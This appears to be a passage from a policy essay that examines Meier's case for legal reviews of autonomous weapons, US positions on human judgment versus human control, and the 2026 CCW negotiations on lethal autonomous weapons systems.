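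Ordinary weapons raise a milder version of the same problem. A bus can drive up to a bridge while a missile is in the air, and the commander's legal responsibility depends on what he or she could reasonably have expected at launch. An autonomous weapon that flies for a few minutes over a small area may be little different. If it flies for several hours over a whole district, the commander's expectations become mostly guesswork, which is the situation that worried Moyes in Sanremo. Tight limits on flight time and area can therefore answer much of the objection, but existing law does not specify what those limits should be.

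Limits also have to hold in wartime. The cluster munitions that Human Rights Watch cites as a precedent fell on populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Moyes recalled a government that assured its parliament it had carefully weighed the usefulness of cluster munitions against the risk to civilians. When asked what data it had gathered on civilian harm in places where it had used them, the government had none. He complained that reviews assess a hypothetical use of a weapon and offer no good way to learn from the harm it later causes.

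AI systems also inform the commander's judgement. In his 2022 Lieber Institute article, Meier describes three from Army demonstrations. TITAN turns sensor data into targeting data, Prometheus helps identify the targets, and FIRESTORM matches them with weapons. Together they cut the time between receiving sensor data and choosing a weapon from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. A commander still decides whether to attack, so Meier concludes that none of the three is a weapon or would require a weapons review. He asks whether the United States should extend reviews to such systems, but says this might be infeasible or too burdensome.

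The gap is awkward for his argument, because if the commander's judgement is the final safeguard, the software that shapes it needs checking at least as much as the missile does. American policy requires reviews only of weapons and weapon systems. Parties to the Protocol have less room to leave such software out, because Article 36 also covers "means" of warfare. Buchan argues that this includes systems such as Lavender, which Israel has used to mark suspected militants in Gaza for human analysts to check.

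Relying on commanders also requires being able to hold them responsible. Command responsibility makes officers answerable for their subordinates' crimes, but Human Rights Watch argues that it would not cover a machine's mistakes. Restrictions set by a review could partly close this gap. An officer who sends Buchan's vehicle into a storm against written instructions has made a culpable choice. But if the officer follows the instructions and the vehicle still kills a family, it is much less clear that anyone is to blame.

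### A ban is therefore unnecessary

Meier has been more cautious than this conclusion. In the abstract of his chapter in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Meier, 2018), he describes the groups seeking a ban and those who expect technology to make weapons more discriminate, and calls it "the unanswered question" which of them is right.

Meier's clearest point here is that states joining a treaty against a weapon make "a political decision" to restrict it, and do not necessarily find that it is inherently indiscriminate or causes unnecessary suffering. He told the Sanremo meeting that the United States, which has not joined the treaty banning cluster munitions, still regards them as lawful weapons with a legitimate military purpose. His argument is a good answer to anyone who treats a ban, or a long list of countries that want one, as proof that autonomous weapons are already illegal.

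But it does not show that a ban is unnecessary. If states ban weapons for political reasons, a lawyer's finding that a weapon is lawful cannot settle whether they should ban it. De Vidts and Beruto record Cathcart saying on the same panel that states can prohibit, for other reasons, "weapons that would easily pass the Article 36 review". He regarded arms control as a separate and valuable tool, and said Canada runs a policy review alongside the legal one to decide whether it wants a weapon that its lawyers have approved.

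Meier came close to the same view in 2022, when he considered whether legal reviews could enforce the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. He concluded that they could not do so alone, partly because "lawyers are not ethicists". He was not discussing a treaty, but the objection to letting machines choose whom to kill is also an ethical one, and by his own account a legal reviewer is the wrong person to judge it.

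Article 36 also objects that only a state considering an autonomous weapon would review it. The people likely to face the weapon would have no say, and Moyes noted that civilians in foreign countries have no representation in any review. He called it "distinctly misguided" to claim that existing reviews would resolve all the problems weapons cause, but he wanted to keep the reviews. He proposed that states agree on a standard for human control and oblige one another to review new weapons against it. Such a standard would make reviewers' work easier by giving them a specific rule to apply.

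A treaty would not make reviews redundant either. Cathcart feared that too much cynicism about reviews would encourage the idea that war has no limits, particularly among states that have not accepted Article 36. If the United States stayed outside a ban on autonomous weapons, as it has stayed outside the ban on cluster munitions, its own reviews would remain one of the few checks on what it builds.

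## How the position developed and how it fits US policy

Meier's case for weapons reviews began as a proposal for what diplomats should discuss. In November 2014, six months after the first expert meeting on LAWS, the parties to the CCW were planning the next year's work. In *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, Meier (2014) spoke for the United States and asked for at least five more days on the subject, with more attention to how states evaluate new weapons. He thought this could produce a set of best practices for developing LAWS, possibly in a document all parties could accept by the convention's 2016 review conference.

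In the same speech, he called it premature to decide where the talks should lead. The United States had no general objection to new binding rules on weapons, however. He told the meeting that it had long supported a legally binding protocol on mines other than anti-personnel mines, and still preferred that outcome. He was in his tenth year of CCW work and had taken part in the negotiations on those mines and on cluster munitions.

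In April 2015, again representing the government, he repeated that it was too early to settle on an outcome. He added that Directive 3000.09 "neither encourages nor prohibits" the development of LAWS. This is accurate, since the Directive sets conditions for building autonomous weapons without making them a goal. The Directive also leaves the government free to build them, which a preemptive ban would prevent.

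Meier made his most developed proposal on 11 April 2016, still speaking for the United States. He asked that year's review conference to begin work on a document of best practices for comprehensive weapons reviews. He now specified that it should not be legally binding, and he called it an "interim step" while the talks continued. He also assured delegates that such a document would not endorse LAWS. They had some reason to wonder whether it would, because guidance on approving weapons can look like permission to build them.

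The conference set up the formal expert group on LAWS, but the group's work moved beyond reviews. In the group's 2023 mandate, which the United Nations (2025) reprinted in a meeting report, the parties asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" and did not mention weapons reviews.

### Human judgment and human control

In the 2016 statement Meier also objected to the phrase "meaningful human control", which he said many delegations found subjective and hard to understand. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment" because the human role is not limited to the moment when someone decides to engage a target.

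The complaint about subjectivity is weak, since "appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful". In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term and said no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. The better argument is that control differs from judgment. The submission gives the example of an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but exercises hardly any judgment, reflexively pressing a button to approve each strike the weapon recommends.

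Suppose an army wants to destroy enemy tanks in a valley. A soldier could approve targets proposed by software at a rate of 300 an hour, or one every 12 seconds. Or an officer could spend a day studying the valley, confirm that the villagers have left, and launch a drone that picks out tanks by itself for two hours. The officer has thought much harder about the use of force than the soldier, and a rule that allowed only the soldier's method would be hard to defend.

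Suppose a bus carrying refugees enters the valley an hour after the launch. The soldier has at least a chance of noticing it. The officer made a sound judgment in the morning but did not take account of the bus, and nobody can call off the drone if nobody is watching it. Supporters of meaningful human control can also reply that they include the word "meaningful" to rule out cases like 12 seconds of button-pressing. The two standards then differ mainly over whether a person must be able to control each attack as it happens, which the American standard does not always require.

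The government's other example is an Air Force system that takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot afterwards. This shows that taking control away from people can serve their intentions. But engineers can safely assume that a pilot doesn't want to crash, while it is harder for them to know whether an officer would still attack a tank with a bus beside it.

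### Meier's scholarly work

Meier was developing the same ideas under his own name. The Temple International & Comparative Law Journal posted the contents of its spring 2016 issue on 10 April, the day before he presented his proposal in Geneva. The issue included his article on comprehensive weapons reviews, the process he asked diplomats to describe. It also included an article by Rebecca Crootof on "meaningful human control", a phrase he criticised the next day.

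The title of his 2017 chapter in the *Research Handbook on Remote Warfare*, "The strategic implications of lethal autonomous weapons", goes beyond legal review. A legal review doesn't assess strategy, so a reviewer could approve a weapon that makes wars more likely or harder to stop. In its 2024 submission, the government responded to that worry by saying it was premature to conclude that autonomous weapons lead to escalation, since responsible states had used them for years without that result. It accepted that badly designed or poorly tested ones might. Meier may have given a different answer.

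Of the three works, the 2018 chapter in *Complex Battlespaces* addresses a ban most directly. In the abstract, Meier leaves open whether a ban's supporters are right and says he will examine the question through the meaning of autonomy, the Defense Department's plans for autonomous systems, the applicable law and the review process. The US government stated its position more bluntly in November 2017, after Meier had left its delegation, in a briefing paper entitled "Why the U.S. Delegation Does Not Support a Ban on LAWS".

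Meier's own views on comprehensive reviews cannot be distinguished from official policy. He may have been defending a policy he was given, or the policy may have reflected his advice. His own views are easier to identify when he volunteers something the government had no reason to publicize, such as the admission about unreviewed weapons in his 2026 essay. But that essay concerns an ordinary missile, so it does not show whether his opinion of autonomous weapons has changed.

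### US policy after he left the delegation

Meier's American successors in Geneva kept his emphasis on reviews. In a 2017 paper, they argued that autonomous weapons seem unique in how far they let developers consider targeting issues in advance. If engineers can program how a weapon will behave in a given situation, lawyers can examine the programming, which is a good reason for a comprehensive review. The argument also gives some support to the critics, who say that part of the decision to attack moves from the commander to the designer.

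In September 2020 the government offered the nearest thing to the best practices Meier had wanted by 2016. The United States, in *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), recommended that:

- developers consult lawyers regularly, so that legal problems surface early;
- lawyers check modified weapons, and look again at old weapons when forces plan to use them in significantly different ways;
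- reviewers advise developers on ways to reduce harm to civilians;
- realistic testing show reviewers how a weapon is likely to behave in different settings.

The delegation also wanted states to share their good practices, and even reviews of particular weapons, where security and commercial secrecy allowed. Sharing would partly answer the complaint that reviewers work in isolation, although a government could use the exceptions to withhold almost anything. In the same statement, the delegation said it was not persuaded that a new treaty was necessary. It argued that existing law already provided a robust framework and that rapid technical change could make new rules obsolete.

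The following year the US government went from doubting a treaty to helping block a proposal to negotiate one. According to Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021), the expert group's Belgian chair had drafted a report proposing a mandate to "negotiate an instrument". On the last day a few states, including the United States, Britain, India and Russia, used the consensus rule to block it.

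By March 2023, 33 countries in the Americas had called for a binding treaty, and the State Department replied that it was "not the right time". According to *‘Not the right time’* in Breaking Defense, the department thought negotiations would probably fail because states still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was. It suggested that states first adopt a 2022 proposal by the United States and five allies on how existing law applies, if only as an intermediate step. Meier had made a similar argument for an interim document seven years earlier.

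"Not yet" was a reasonable answer in 2014, when the talks had barely begun, but it is harder to accept after a decade, particularly as the United States had some part in the confusion over what LAWS are. Meier told delegates in 2016 that they did not yet need a definition. In 2024 the US government acknowledged that the lack of agreement about the weapons' characteristics had led states to want different outcomes. The two positions are compatible, because a government can explain how the law applies to all weapons without defining a particular class, whereas a treaty has to define what it covers. But a state that opposes a treaty has little reason to settle the definition quickly.

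The government also changed how it used existing weapons in its argument. In 2016 Meier had said that the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems were outside the scope of the talks. In its 2024 submission the government said it intended the Directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system to describe weapons like Aegis, and cited Aegis and Patriot as proof that states have used such weapons for decades "without legal controversy". The Directive's category need not match the one under discussion in Geneva, but it is awkward to keep Aegis out of the talks and then rely on its record to reassure delegates. Weapons can also cause accidents without causing legal controversy. Breaking Defense mentions a 2003 incident in which an air-defence system killed friendly pilots.

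American policy was by then much broader than weapons reviews. The Directive added senior approvals, training and monitoring. In 2023 the government also launched a political declaration on military uses of AI, including uses that involve no weapon. For example, an algorithm that mistakes civilians for terrorists can get people killed even if a person fires the missile, and a treaty on LAWS might not cover it. More than 50 states had endorsed the declaration by May 2024, but it is not binding. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group, told Breaking Defense that a state could endorse it and then violate its principles "with impunity".

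In 2023 the United States and six allies also submitted Draft Articles to the expert group. These would prohibit autonomous weapons designed to target civilians, to cause harm that is always disproportionate, or to carry out attacks for which no commander would be responsible. Existing law already covers most of this. The provisions on targeting are more useful, because a weapons review mostly leaves targeting to the commander. A commander could rely on an autonomous function only in good faith and with due diligence, and whether this was lawful might depend on how well the function was expected to perform, what the alternatives were and how urgent the situation was. Relying on the same software could therefore be lawful for a ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile but unlawful for an officer with an hour to spare and a trained observer available.

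The 2024 submission did not permanently rule out a treaty. The government wanted the expert group to work out how existing law applies and then identify any gaps. It also warned that new bans might discourage precise weapons and leave armies using cruder ones that kill more civilians. Meier had made this argument about homing munitions at Sanremo, and it was now official policy.

### The 2026 talks

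By 2026 the expert group's draft text included weapons reviews in a section on preventing harm throughout a weapon's life. The section opened by saying that states should take these measures "in addition to their legal obligations". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that reviews are already a legal obligation for many states under Article 36, and asked for the phrase to be deleted. Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked for the same deletion in March so that the section could become the basis for binding rules.

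The group's final session began on 31 August. The chair, a Dutch ambassador, warned delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A majority supported the draft, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions. Le Poidevin (2026), reporting for Reuters in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, quoted a senior diplomat as saying that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Washington wanted something closer to guidelines than to a treaty, repeating its argument that humanitarian law already provides a framework. Diplomats told Le Poidevin that the United States had formally approached at least six countries for support.

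On the last day, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They removed requirements that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner and that people review targets identified by AI before an attack, as well as a provision on ethical considerations. The group then adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch thought the report failed to reflect the progress states had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

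These deletions are hard to reconcile with the case for reviews. Meier said engineers must demonstrate that an autonomous weapon is predictable and reliable before a lawyer can review it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026) that several provisions of the Pentagon's 2023 Directive resemble the deleted ones. The United States was therefore unwilling to recommend to others, even in a non-binding text, some of the requirements it had set for itself.

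The State Department did not answer the Post's questions. The American view that the law of war imposes duties on people, not machines, may have made its lawyers wary of a text about how weapons must behave, but that would not explain deleting a requirement for people to review targets. The government was also rewriting the Directive at the time, and may not have wanted to endorse standards it was about to change. Either way, Meier's earlier statements for the government do not commit him to its position in 2026, and what he said about predictability suggests a different view.

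The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Brazil and six other countries proposed negotiations on binding rules, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting them. Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, which favours a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that delegates had bracketed all the proposal's operative parts by Thursday evening. Some wanted an instrument that would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". That was close to the approach the United States had urged for years.

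Supporters of a treaty kept making concessions through Friday night. At about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", without saying whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly refused both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed from the text by half past three. Løvold blames the United States and Russia jointly, but the specific objections he reports from the last hours are Russian, so the US role in the final wording is less clear than its role in September's deletions.

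The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The mandate allows either a binding protocol or the kind of voluntary guidance that Meier proposed in 2016, though the United States or Russia can still veto a binding protocol.
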